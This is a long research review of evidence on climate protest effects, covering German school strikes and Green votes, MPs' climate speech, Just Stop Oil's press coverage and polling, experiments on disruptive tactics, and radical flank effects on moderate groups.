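Strikes could help the Greens by bringing new voters to the polls or by winning voters from other parties. Average turnout was 67%, and it rose by only 0.14 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in strike participation, which may be due to chance. So most of the extra Green votes must have come from other parties.

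Which parties lost votes to the Greens is less clear. In the election results, the Left, the liberal FDP and the far-right AfD did worse where more people had marched, while the losses of the two largest parties, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats, were not statistically significant. But in a survey the researchers also used, the new Green supporters came mainly from those two parties.

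The researchers used the survey, a daily telephone poll with 76,563 respondents, to test whether children had persuaded their parents. They looked for people who had not voted Green at the last federal election but now intended to. Among respondents living with children under 18, their share rose by 0.46 percentage points (0.28 to 0.64) for each standard-deviation increase in local participation. It didn't rise among other respondents. The increase appeared only among parents aged 31 to 55, who are the most likely to have children at school.

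This explanation has the best support of the three the researchers tested, because it is the only one they checked against how people meant to vote. It is also plausible, since evaluations of environmental lessons have found that children can make their parents more concerned about the climate. But the poll didn't record the children's ages or whether they had joined a strike. Parents may have changed their minds without any conversation at home, because the strikes made them think about their children's future.

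Fabel and colleagues also studied people who travelled to strikes in other counties. Neighbours back home couldn't see those marches, but the Green vote in the travellers' home counties still rose by 0.51 points per standard deviation, compared with 0.36 for strikes held in the county itself. The researchers roughly estimate that there was one extra Green vote at home for every 40 people who travelled. They infer that strikers talked to family and friends. Another possibility is that many of these travellers came from commuter towns where young families were already moving towards the Greens.

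Persuaded parents probably can't explain the whole effect. Even if every voter had been a parent, a rise of 0.46 points would be less than 0.76, although the poll and the election results use somewhat different scales.

The second explanation is that Green politicians responded to the strikes and voters rewarded them. The researchers collected 288,490 tweets by 499 members of the federal parliament and compared each member's tweets on days with many local strikers to those on days with few. The share of Green members' tweets that were about climate change rose by 1.05 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in participation, while the average share for all members was 5.9%. Members of the Left reacted less, and the CDU/CSU, Social Democrats and FDP showed no clear reaction. AfD members may have tweeted slightly more about climate change, but mostly to criticise the strikes.

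Local newspaper coverage is the third possible explanation. On the day after a strike, papers in areas with one standard deviation more participation ran 0.15 more climate articles than usual, an increase of 9%. The average paper published about 590 more climate articles in 2019 than in 2018, and this increase was 128 articles larger for each additional standard deviation of participation. Some of these articles were reports on the strikes themselves. Big-city papers may also inflate the figure of 128, because they publish more articles on every subject and their readers live where the largest marches took place.

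Both results show that the strikes coincided with more talk about the climate. Neither shows that a tweet or an article changed anyone's vote.

### Repeated strikes and strikes elsewhere

António Valentim, a political scientist then at Yale, also found that strikes raised the Green vote, and that repeated strikes raised it more, according to ICS-ULisboa's *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*. He used his own record of German strikes to compare changes over time in places with and without them. His additional analyses suggest that repetition persuaded voters of the movement's policy positions rather than only making the issue more salient. He found no effect on other environmentally friendly behaviour. The effect of repetition is hard to separate from local enthusiasm, because towns that hold many strikes have more committed activists than towns that hold one.

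Strikes also spread between places with little previous green activism. Böken (2023), in *Global Networks, Local Protests*, combined strike records from 1,508 European regions with data on Facebook friendships between their residents. He measured each region's exposure to strikes in other countries, giving more weight to places where its residents had more friends, and used the weather in those places as an instrumental variable. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure doubled the chance of a local strike the following week, from a baseline of about 2%. The effect held whether or not the region had a Green party or a record of voting for one. This slightly weakens the objection that strikes were only a sign that a place was already green.

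Böken also studied the European election of May 2019, held days after another global strike. One standard deviation more exposure to strikes abroad raised the Green vote by 2.5 points, and the effect was only slightly smaller in regions without strikes of their own. That is more than three times the German estimate for local participation. The two scales differ, but it would still be surprising if a friend's strike in another country affected votes more than a march in one's own town. Regions with many foreign friendships also tend to be more international in outlook, and his adjustments for income, education and past votes may not fully remove that difference.

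However, the German comparison understates the total effect if exposure through friends matters at all. People in counties with few strikers had friends in counties with many, so the strikes would have raised the Green vote in both.

Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) studied the same European election in *From Streets to Ballots*. Among regions that held a strike on 15 March, Green parties did better where the day was dry and the marches were presumably larger. Radical-right parties also did better in the dry regions, by more than twice as much, which the researchers read as a possible backlash. But they don't list country among their adjustments. If the day was dry across a country with a strong radical-right party, the results would therefore look like a backlash even if the strikes had changed nothing. Fabel and colleagues compared German counties only within the same state and found that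 the AfD did worse where more people had marched.

The American part of the paper is about attention to climate change. In weeks with more climate protests, Americans searched for it more on Google and television news gave it more airtime, even when items that mentioned protests were excluded. Hussain and colleagues also compared local media markets day by day and found that protests on rainy days were followed by fewer searches than protests on dry days. After they adjusted for date and place, however, the estimated rise in searches after dry-day protests was indistinguishable from zero.

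These voting results may not carry over to roadblocks, for which Streyczek found no clear effect on Green support.

### What politicians said

Parliaments publish their debates, so researchers can count how often a member mentions the climate after a local strike. Schürmann (2024), in *The impact of local protests on political elite communication*, did this for Germany, using speeches and Facebook posts. He looked at the ten weeks between the first global strike and the second, on 24 May 2019.

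Members of parliament with more strikes in their districts mentioned the movement more often, both on Facebook and in parliament. They also mentioned environmental policy more often in parliament, but not on Facebook. Members with four strikes in their district brought it up in parliament three to four times as often as members with none.

That ratio is based on only 287 references to environmental policy, made by 84 members in those debates. A single strike made no measurable difference compared with none. Schürmann adjusted for each member's previous attention to the subject and for local education, income and opinion on climate protection. Districts that could organise four strikes on one day may still have differed in other ways.

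Barrie, Fleming and Rowan (2023), in *Does Protest Influence Political Speech?*, found the reverse pattern in Britain. They followed 553 members of parliament from June 2017 to December 2019 and compared each member's behaviour after a local strike with that member's usual behaviour. On the day of a strike, members posted 0.21 more climate tweets than usual, about one extra tweet for every five strikes. The effect shrank over the following days and was larger for Labour members than for Conservatives. Labour members were also more likely to attend strikes and tweet about them.

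Strikes had no detectable effect on speeches in the House of Commons. Most took place on Fridays, when many members are away in their constituencies, so the researchers also checked the next sitting day and the following week. They then looked at two debates in October 2019, triggered by environmental petitions, in which any member could easily have brought up climate change. Members from places with many recent strikes were somewhat more likely to do so, but the difference was not statistically significant.

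Timing may explain part of the disagreement between the two countries. Schürmann found no significant effect in the first week after the strike, only in the weeks after that. Barrie and colleagues mostly looked for a reaction within a week, so they could have missed a member who waited three weeks for a suitable debate. Brexit may also have played a part, since it took up much of the Commons' time in 2019. However, Barrie and colleagues' method is better at ruling out lasting differences between constituencies, because it compares the same members over time. Hussain and colleagues found that British members from constituencies with more protests spoke more about the climate, but warn that they couldn't separate the effect of the protests from other causes.

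Across the whole Commons, climate speeches rose from 1.0 a day in 2017 and 2018 to 3.6 a day in 2019. These local comparisons would not capture any contribution the strikes made to that national rise. On 1 May 2019, the Commons backed a non-binding motion by the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, to declare a climate emergency. When he introduced it, he referred to an "unprecedented upsurge of climate activism".

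A politician risks much less by talking about the climate more often than by voting for a petrol tax. Neither study tested whether members who spoke up also supported stronger laws, and Barrie and colleagues raise the possibility that politicians sometimes talk instead of making policy.

### Whether the gains lasted

The Greens' local advantage lasted at least two years. Fabel and colleagues got similar estimates for the 2019 elections and for those in 2020 and 2021, even though the pandemic had stopped most marches. They take this as a sign that the strikes changed people's attitudes as well as how much attention they paid to climate change, because Covid had by then drawn attention away from other issues. But Germans still ranked climate and energy second only to the virus in 2020 polls, which weakens their argument.

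Favourable press coverage did not last as long. Clean Energy Wire's *German climate activists' media image on the decline* describes the research institute Media Tenor's analysis of 19 media outlets. Reporting on the young activists was positive until the third quarter of 2020 but was much more negative a year later, at the height of the federal election campaign.

Nationally, the Greens then lost much of what they had gained. They won 20.5% of the German vote in the 2019 European election and 11.9% in 2024, and their share in federal elections fell from 14.7% in 2021 to 11.6% in 2025. These totals can't show whether the effect of the strikes wore off, because the Greens had joined the federal government in late 2021 and voters were judging its record during an energy crisis and a weak economy. Some people who still wanted stronger climate policy may also have voted tactically for another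 party. Even as the Greens declined everywhere, their share in counties with large strikes could have stayed higher than it would have been without the strikes. Researchers could test this by extending the county comparison to the 2024 and 2025 elections.

The decline among young voters is harder to reconcile with a lasting change in attitudes. Support for the Greens fell sharply among young Germans in the 2024 European election, while more of them voted for the far right, according to DW's *Why are young German voters abandoning the Greens?* (2024). These voters included people who were of school age during the strikes, since a pupil who was 15 at the first global strike was 20 by the election.

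## Does disruptive protest win or lose public support?

Disruptive protest usually makes people think worse of the protesters, but it rarely makes them less worried about climate change. Its effect on support for the policy the protesters want is less certain. Of six experiments that measured it, three found no effect, two found a loss and one found a small gain.

"Public support" can mean at least four things: approval of the protest group, approval of the wider climate movement, concern about climate change, and support for the policy the group demands. One can change without the others. For example, someone might dislike Just Stop Oil, donate to Greenpeace, worry about climate change and also support more drilling in the North Sea.

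Polls often don't separate these meanings. In an American poll summarised by the Climate Advocacy Lab, a resource for climate campaigners, 69% of Republicans, 43% of independents and 27% of Democrats said that nonviolent disruptive protests decreased their support for climate action. Only 13% of all respondents said the protests increased it. But some people may give the first answer because such a poll offers few other ways to express dislike of the protests, and they may not know what they would have thought without them. Comparing people's views on the climate with and without a protest gives stronger evidence.

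### Just Stop Oil: famous and unpopular

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, examined British newspaper coverage from March 2022 to March 2025 alongside opinion polls. Over those three years, Just Stop Oil got considerably more coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a lawful march in London at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but Just Stop Oil's disruptions drew more coverage that month.

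Most of this coverage was about disorder. In a press database, civil unrest was the most common category for the articles, followed by crime. Tennis was nearly as common as climate change. But the sports stories reached new readers. In July 2023, after activists interrupted Wimbledon and a cricket match between England and Australia, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157.

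Coverage of Just Stop Oil was mostly hostile. The *Daily Mail*, the paper with Britain's highest paid circulation, ran over 2,500 articles that mentioned the group, and about a third of them contained the word "eco-zealots". Berglund and colleagues found no positive comment about the group in the articles they read. The *Mail* was much kinder to people who sawed down cameras enforcing a London charge on polluting cars, so lawbreaking alone doesn't explain its hostility to Just Stop Oil.

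Activists also had fewer chances to explain themselves. In the study's random samples of articles, the share quoting an activist roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023. Even in the left-leaning *Guardian*, the number of articles that clearly stated the group's demand fell from 19 of 27 in the first month to two of 34 in the second.

In late July 2023 the researchers asked 250 people about Just Stop Oil. The sample was not representative of the country. Of these people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17, or 7%, could describe its demand reasonably accurately. An earlier account of polling from that month put the number at zero. An answer counted as accurate only if it specified new oil or fossil fuel production. Answers that the group wanted to end all oil use immediately did not count, so many more than 7% may have known roughly what the protesters opposed.

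In a separate YouGov survey, 16% of the public had a favourable view of the group, including 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservatives. Yet 82% agreed that climate change was an important issue, as did 74% of 2019 Conservative voters. Concern remained high and steady throughout the campaign in polls from 2021 to 2025.

These polls make a large backlash against climate action very unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one, because a typical poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points. A small rise, such as the 1.62 points that Brehm and Gruhl estimated for German civil disobedience, would have been just as hard to detect. There was also little room for a rise. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, a report on surveys of the British public, suggests that general attempts to raise concern may now achieve less because concern is already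 high.

### The swing on oil licences

Just Stop Oil probably drew more attention to oil licences. Only about 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned licences, but coverage of the two subjects tended to rise and fall together. British newspapers ran 106 articles mentioning oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August, and the increase followed a surge in coverage of the group. The correlation disappeared in the months when Just Stop Oil got the most coverage, because journalists then wrote about the protesters instead of licences.

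The correlation between coverage of Just Stop Oil and coverage of new oil and gas licences has another possible explanation. In the same months, the Conservative government and the Labour opposition took opposing positions on licences, and their disagreement was itself news. Ministers also mentioned Just Stop Oil when they attacked Labour's plan to ban new licences, so every report of such an attack counted as coverage of both subjects. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation, but they think coincidence is unlikely.

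Public opinion moved against the ban the group wanted. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it. By June the two sides were level, and by July opponents were ahead. When YouGov asked on 31 July whether the government was right to issue new licences, 42% said it was right and 27% wrong. By February 2025 supporters were ahead again, by about as much as in May 2023.

The researchers attribute the swing to the government's messaging. Ministers argued that Britain needed its own oil and gas after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Most of the people who changed their minds had voted Conservative in 2019, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly towards a ban. Voters following their own party's leaders would produce this pattern. A general reaction against roadblocks should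 also have shown up among Labour voters, most of whom did not view Just Stop Oil favourably either.

Their other argument is weaker. They reason that few people knew Just Stop Oil wanted a ban, so the group could hardly have turned people against one. But a voter who heard Shapps link Labour's policy to an unpopular group could turn against the policy without knowing the group's exact demand. The government may have used the protesters' unpopularity to turn its own supporters against the ban. If so, the campaign contributed to the swing, though only through its opponents and only for a time. The researchers say it is impossible to know whether the parties would have taken the same positions without the protests.

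### What happens when people read about a blockade

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports the best-known survey experiments on disruptive tactics. The dilemma is that extreme actions, meaning those people see as harmful or highly disruptive, can put pressure on institutions but lose popular support. Participants were less supportive of movements that used such actions, and their negative reactions also made them support the cause less, largely regardless of their politics.

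The researchers' earlier version, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, describes experiments on protests for animal rights, for Black Lives Matter and against Donald Trump. It attributes the loss of support to people feeling that they had less in common with the movement after reading about extreme tactics. None of those protests was about the climate, so other researchers have since tested whether the result applies to climate protests.

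Disruptive protest can lower public opinion of the protesters. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave 1,698 people in Germany one of three invented news reports about a protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters stood in a park beside the ministry, blocked the street next to it, or blocked the street and were attacked by a driver. On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the action was 8.0 for the park protest and 5.9 for the blockade without an attack. Support was 5.6 when the driver attacked, so the attack did not win the protesters more support.

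Support for the protesters' demands, feelings about other climate activists and voting intentions were about the same in all three groups. The researchers recruited through social media and an email list, and their sample was two-thirds male and leaned left, which probably explains the high score of 8.0. But they found much the same pattern among women, older people, car users and right-leaning voters.

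*How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues, 2026) also found a loss of sympathy in Germany but no change in policy support. Peaceful demonstrations made people more sympathetic, while blockades and attacks on artworks made them less sympathetic. The loss was concentrated among left-leaning people, since right-leaning people had so little sympathy to begin with that it hardly changed.

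*Does Climate Protest Work?* (Bugden, 2020) found nearly the opposite among left-leaning Americans. In an experiment, 1,421 people saw descriptions of protests. Civil disobedience increased support for the climate movement among Democrats, while peaceful marches increased support among both Democrats and independents. Neither tactic affected Republicans, and no group became less supportive. The gains came only from people who were most certain that humans cause climate change. The study appeared two years before activists began throwing soup at paintings, so "civil disobedience" may have brought milder actions to mind.

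In a later American study, *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) tested whether a scientist's involvement helps a protest. They gave 2,856 people a news report about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions, an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or took part in it.

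Participants supported the activists less when the activists broke the law, but the tactic had no apparent effect on whether participants wanted more offshore drilling. The data were about eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, but the ratio fell to less than three when the analysis accounted for party loyalties. The scientist didn't make participants more supportive of the activists or their cause, and didn't change how much they trusted environmental scientists.

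Disruption may even increase concern. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a building and spray-painted it. In both experiments, they judged the blockaders more immoral and supported them less. In the British experiment, people who read about the blockade also became more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than those who read about the rally, and their support for the wider movement didn't fall. It made no difference whether the target was a fossil fuel company or a shop.

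A French study, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found wider harm in an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 people. Some read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure, and a control group read about none of these. The extreme actions reduced support for the protest group, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for harsher actions. A German experiment with over 11,000 people, summarised on the research page *Pillar 2 political actors*, also found that disruptive tactics reduced climate awareness and support for protests.

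Political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt studied how people responded to coverage of two protests, a motorway blockade in Denmark and an interrupted snooker match in Britain. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), people who read an article about one of them were 10 to 19% more likely to name climate change as a major issue. Their general concern about climate change did not change, and they became slightly less favourable to the activists' demands. For example, people who read about the Danish protest became more likely to support building new motorways, which the activists wanted to stop. The increase in salience was considerably larger than the drop in support for the demands.

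### Extinction Rebellion in April 2019

The fullest before-and-after evidence on a disruptive protest comes from Extinction Rebellion's occupation of central London. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, surveyed the same people before, during and after the occupation. The share who had heard of the group rose from 9% to 48% during the protests and was 50% afterwards.

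Environmental concern rose by 0.06 standard deviations during the protests and was 0.16 above its starting level a few weeks later. Both changes are small. Concern rose no more among people who had newly heard of Extinction Rebellion than among people who still hadn't, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to the group. The school strikes and the Attenborough documentary could also have contributed.

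Average support for the disruption did not change significantly, but opinions about it spread further apart. Support rose among people who had newly heard of the group and stayed flat among those who hadn't. Concern about the environment did not polarise in this way.

The YouGov polls from the same weeks showed a much larger change. Kenward and Brick report that the share naming the environment as a top issue rose from roughly 17% before the protests to 27% afterwards, a slightly smaller rise than the Climate Emergency Fund reports. They call this question a more sensitive measure of concern, but it is better described as a measure of salience, which can rise without more people becoming worried, as happened in Germany that year.

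Extinction Rebellion paid for the study, and Kenward had taken part in the protests. The researchers disclosed both facts, published their data and registered most of their hypotheses before the analysis. Only 442 of the original 832 respondents remained by the last survey, which is a larger problem because the people who dropped out may have reacted differently from those who stayed.

The result may also depend on how large the protest was and whom it affected. The April protests drew a large and diverse crowd. Later in 2019, the group held a protest in Canning Town, east London, that disproportionately affected poorer and ethnic-minority Londoners. Kenward and Brick think it probably damaged the group's popularity, and the movement's growth slowed afterwards.

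### How much depends on the newspaper

Most people learn about a protest from journalists, so some of their apparent reaction to its tactics may be a reaction to the coverage. Kenward and Brick tested this with a separate sample of 1,441 people in the first day or so of the April protests, excluding anyone who already knew much about Extinction Rebellion. Participants saw a BBC news clip, a *Daily Mail* article, a video made by the activists or, as a control, a clip about Shakespeare's house.

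The activists' video raised support for the disruption by 0.6 standard deviations, and the BBC clip raised it slightly. The *Mail* article did not affect support, but it slightly reduced people's intention to take part in activism. Even the activists' video raised that intention by only 0.1 standard deviations, much less than it raised support. Only the activists' video made people more dissatisfied with the government's climate policy, and no version raised average concern about the environment.

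The *Mail* article was fairly neutral, unlike most of the newspaper's later coverage of Just Stop Oil. It was also the only written item, so any difference in the comparison could be due to the newspaper, the format or both.

In a study described in University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, Meyer and colleagues (2025) analysed German reporting on Fridays for Future and Last Generation, including whose perspectives it offered and how emotional its language was. This kind of analysis can show what readers encountered but not how it affected them. Newspapers also tend to cover the most radical tactics most harshly, so it is hard to tell whether readers' dislike comes from the tactics or from the tone of the coverage. In *Do Words Matter*, Testori and Bechtoldt (2026) therefore vary tactic and tone separately in two experiments and measure how each affects what people will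 give up for climate action.

### Why experiments and field studies disagree

Experiments and studies of real campaigns disagree less about disruptive protest than their reputations suggest. Experiments have a reputation for finding that it backfires, and studies of real campaigns for finding little or no harm. The table shows the effect of disruptive protest in seven of the studies, and a dash means there is no result for that outcome.

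| Experiment | The group or its action | The wider movement | Concern | The policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French experiment | Down | Down | – | Down |
| Joly and colleagues | Down | No change | – | No change |
| Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues | Down, mainly on the left | Down, mainly on the left | – | No change |
| Dablander and colleagues | Down | – | – | No change |
| Nylund and colleagues, Britain | Down | No change | Up | – |
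| Bugden | – | Up among Democrats | – | – |
| Vandeweerdt, two real protests | – | – | No change | Down slightly |

Opinion of the group or its action fell in every study in the table that measured it, which fits Just Stop Oil's poor poll ratings. Extinction Rebellion did better in 2019, when the BBC clip and the activists' video raised support for its disruption. It is unclear why some experiments also find lower support for the movement or the policy when national polls do not.

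One explanation is whether survey respondents have already heard of the group. Those who haven't can judge it only by the paragraph they read about its roadblock. By 2023 most Germans had already made up their minds about Last Generation, so one more report could change little. Joly and colleagues suspect that this weakened their experiment. They have some evidence for this, since 23% of the people who read about the demonstration in the park later said that the activists had blocked a street.

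But first exposure alone doesn't always reduce support. Extinction Rebellion is a strong test because hardly anyone in Britain had heard of it before April 2019. People who learned about the group during the protests became more supportive of its disruption. The BBC clip had the same effect on viewers who knew little or nothing about the group.

Another explanation is habituation, meaning that people react badly at first and then get used to the disruption. If so, reports about a familiar group should by now have almost no effect. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Vandeweerdt and a colleague, provides a test. They collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest from the two years to October 2025 and picked 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. Just Stop Oil dominated the selection. They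 compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none.

The articles still raised the share of people who named the environment among Britain's top problems by 13%, apparently meaning percentage points, from a base of 13%. Support for a set of three environmental policies rose by 3% from 47%, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% from 54%. Concern didn't measurably change. These results are preliminary, but they count against the idea that the British public had stopped reacting. They also show that an experiment using real articles about a well-known group can produce results like those from the field.

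The results may also depend on which policies were studied. The three in the British study included phasing out new petrol and diesel cars, which was not Just Stop Oil's demand. In Vandeweerdt's earlier study, the backlash was against what the activists had asked for. A protest may therefore raise support for climate policy in general but lower it for the one measure people associate with the protesters. However, the French losses extended to a carbon tax, and Dablander and colleagues found no loss of support for the demand in their news report.

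Weak measurement explains more of the disagreement than the other two explanations do. Everyone in an experiment reads about the protest, but only some of the public notices a real one. Suppose a quarter of the country reads about a blockade, and reading about it lowers their support for a policy by two points. National support then falls by half a point, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. This explanation fits Just Stop Oil less well, because nearly everyone came to know of the group over three years.

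Small experiments can miss such effects too. PsyPost's *New study reveals public’s feelings on climate protest tactics and targets* describes a pilot study that found no significant differences in support between tactics. Its researchers said the sample was probably too small. If the French researchers divided their participants evenly, each version had around 1,600 readers, enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Joly and colleagues had about 570 per version and would often have missed a difference that small. But Dablander and colleagues had over 1,400 for each tactic and still found no effect on policy support, so small samples can't explain every null result.

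The choice of comparison also matters. Several experiments compare a blockade with a peaceful march. Marches can increase sympathy, so a blockade may look harmful even if it doesn't reduce sympathy compared with no protest. Field studies usually compare the periods before and after a protest. The choice of comparison can't explain the French result, which came from comparing each action with no protest.

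Field surveys have biases too. A critique in *Protest movements how effective are they* argues that people interviewed around a major protest may give the answers they think the researchers want, and that a control group doesn't solve this if only the exposed group feels pressure to do so. Such a bias would hide a backlash, but it is less likely to explain the Just Stop Oil polls, in which respondents readily said they disliked the group.

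Average support can also stay the same when some people become more supportive and others less. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* reports on a survey conducted around the time of Just Stop Oil's blockade of the M25, the motorway that circles London. Among people who identified with a moderate climate group, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of climate policy. Among people who didn't, greater awareness tended to go with less support. These tendencies would leave average national support almost unchanged while dividing the public further.

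Neither kind of study has settled how repeated exposure affects public support. Vandeweerdt's participants each read one article, while a regular *Daily Mail* reader could have seen more than 2,500 in three years. She and her colleague say they don't know whether such small effects add up or wear off.

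## Do radical groups help or harm moderate ones?

A protest group that most people dislike can still help its cause if it increases support for lawful groups with similar aims. Friends of the Earth, which lobbies and campaigns lawfully, might gain supporters because Just Stop Oil blocks motorways, or lose them if people blame the whole climate movement for the traffic jams. Researchers call this change in support for moderate groups, whether up or down, the *radical flank effect*. In most climate studies that measured it, support for moderate groups rose slightly or not at all. None of those studies shows that moderate groups secured more of the policies they wanted.

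### Money for the civil rights movement

The term comes from the American sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied donations to civil rights organisations in the 1980s. Many people believed that militant Black activists had reduced white support for the movement. Haines checked this by adding up what seven organisations received from outside sources, such as churches, unions, foundations and companies, between 1952 and 1970. As Morgan recounts in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), a review of Haines's book, Haines ranked the National Urban League as the most moderate and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee as the most radical. Martin Luther King's organisation was the third most radical.

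Moderate civil rights groups' outside income rose from 1957 onwards, and the movement's total income grew sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, income fell for the two most radical groups. Haines concluded that radical groups had made white donors more willing to fund moderate ones.

These figures are stronger evidence that radicals did not reduce moderates' funding than that they increased it. Donations to the movement as a whole rose, so donors may have been responding to the cause or to events in the news. But radical groups' income fell after 1965, which fits Haines's explanation better, because growing sympathy for civil rights should have helped every group. Morgan notes that 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing, though this is less of a problem than the percentage suggests because moderate groups such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP)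 had more complete records. Haines also had no income data for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, although he thought their growing appeal had made moderates more acceptable.

### How the effect could work

People judge a group partly by what they compare it with. A petition looks mild next to a blockade, so the blockade may make the petitioners seem reasonable.

When radicals create a crisis for officials or companies, those targets may also prefer to settle it with moderates. When Rainforest Action Network threatened the American office-supply chain Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples asked the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help. Radicals can help moderates in this way without any change in public opinion, so surveys can't detect the effect.

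The third possibility is that radicals damage the reputation of moderate groups. In five of the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma*, dislike of the movement spread to its cause, and it could spread to moderate groups in the same way. Opponents have a reason to associate moderates with radicals, as Grant Shapps did with Labour and Just Stop Oil. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, add that radicals may also lead the authorities to crack down on everyone and may reduce the number of people who join peaceful protests.

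These processes can all happen at once. The same blockade might make one voter more sympathetic to Friends of the Earth, lead another to see the group as no different from the blockaders, and prompt a minister to quietly invite the group to a meeting.

### Radical tactics or radical demands?

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about the climate and one about animal rights. In the climate experiment, participants first read about an invented group called Climate Action Today, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and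 threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied, organised petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

Reading about the stone-throwing made people less supportive of the radical group and more supportive of the moderate one, Global Warming Warning. Average support for Global Warming Warning was 73.2 among people who read about the radical tactics and 69.3 among those who read about marches. Those who read about the radical tactics were also more willing to act on its behalf, for example by signing a petition (53.1 compared with 48.9). In the animal rights experiment, where the radicals doused streets with blood and entrails, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a different scale. Both increases in support are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

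The first group's demands had no significant effect on support for the second in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to their mission statements. If so, a group such as Last Generation could make others look moderate even though its own demands were modest.

The results support the idea of contrast. After reading about radical tactics, people rated Global Warming Warning's own tactics as less radical and felt they had more in common with the group. The researchers think this milder image made people identify with the group and therefore support it. But they measured these feelings without varying them, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

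The design also made a contrast more likely because participants read about the two groups one after the other. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that with a longer gap, the radicals' bad reputation might have spread to the moderates instead. In daily life, as Testori and Bechtoldt point out, people often see a report about one protest with no second group to compare it with. The experiments also always included a first group, either radical or moderate. They therefore show that a moderate group does better beside radicals than beside other moderates, but not that it does better than it would alone.

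*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, the French study described earlier, however, found no evidence that reading about extreme actions made people more supportive of a more moderate climate group. Its sample of 8,001 was almost five times as large as the one in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the difference in results. The choice of comparison group might explain it, because the French control group read about no protest.

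### Friends of the Earth and the M25

A real campaign is a harder test, because the public isn't given a clear description of each group. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 for a week by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew of the plan in advance and commissioned a nationally representative YouGov survey. Ostarek and colleagues published the results in a journal article in 2024. According to Social Change Lab's first report, 1,741 people answered the survey on 4 November, three days before the blockade began, and 1,415 of them answered again between 14 and 21 November.

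The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the share who supported its goals, measured by a separate question, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. Summaries of the survey differ in which pair of figures they give.

Average support for Friends of the Earth rose from 4.35 to 4.41, and average support for climate policies rose more, from 4.28 to 4.49. Neither rise can be confidently credited to the blockade, because the UN climate conference in Egypt, COP27, took place from 6 to 18 November. Social Change Lab attributes the policy rise largely to COP27 and accepts that the conference could also explain the overall rise for Friends of the Earth.

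Its case for a radical flank effect therefore rests on differences between respondents. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more between the two surveys also warmed more to Friends of the Earth. Each additional point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. If the link is entirely causal and both figures use the survey's own scales, the extra awareness added this much support:

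0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points

That is about a third of the 0.06-point rise. The same share of the 2.6-percentage-point headline figure would be a little under one percentage point.

Even this smaller effect is uncertain, because the researchers didn't control whose awareness grew. Following the same people let them account for permanent differences, such as keen environmentalists knowing more about every climate group, but not for changes during the fortnight. Somebody who followed the news more closely than usual would have seen more of both Just Stop Oil and COP27. Somebody who was already warming to environmental groups might have started noticing stories about activists. The first survey may also have influenced later answers, because asking about both organisations together invited people to compare them.

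Social Change Lab has a reasonable answer to the first objection. If news about COP27 explained the link, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew should also have become more supportive of climate policies. Instead, the relationship was slightly negative, though not statistically significant. That makes COP27 a less likely explanation, but it doesn't address the possibility that people were already warming to environmental groups, or the effect of the survey itself.

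The polarisation described earlier also comes from this survey. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policy among people who felt close to a moderate group and less support among others. The evidence that the blockade caused this split is weak. The split was highly significant for overall awareness, but changes in awareness around the blockade are a better guide to the protest's effect, and for those the split could have been due to chance (P = 0.14).

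### What German newspapers and their readers wrote

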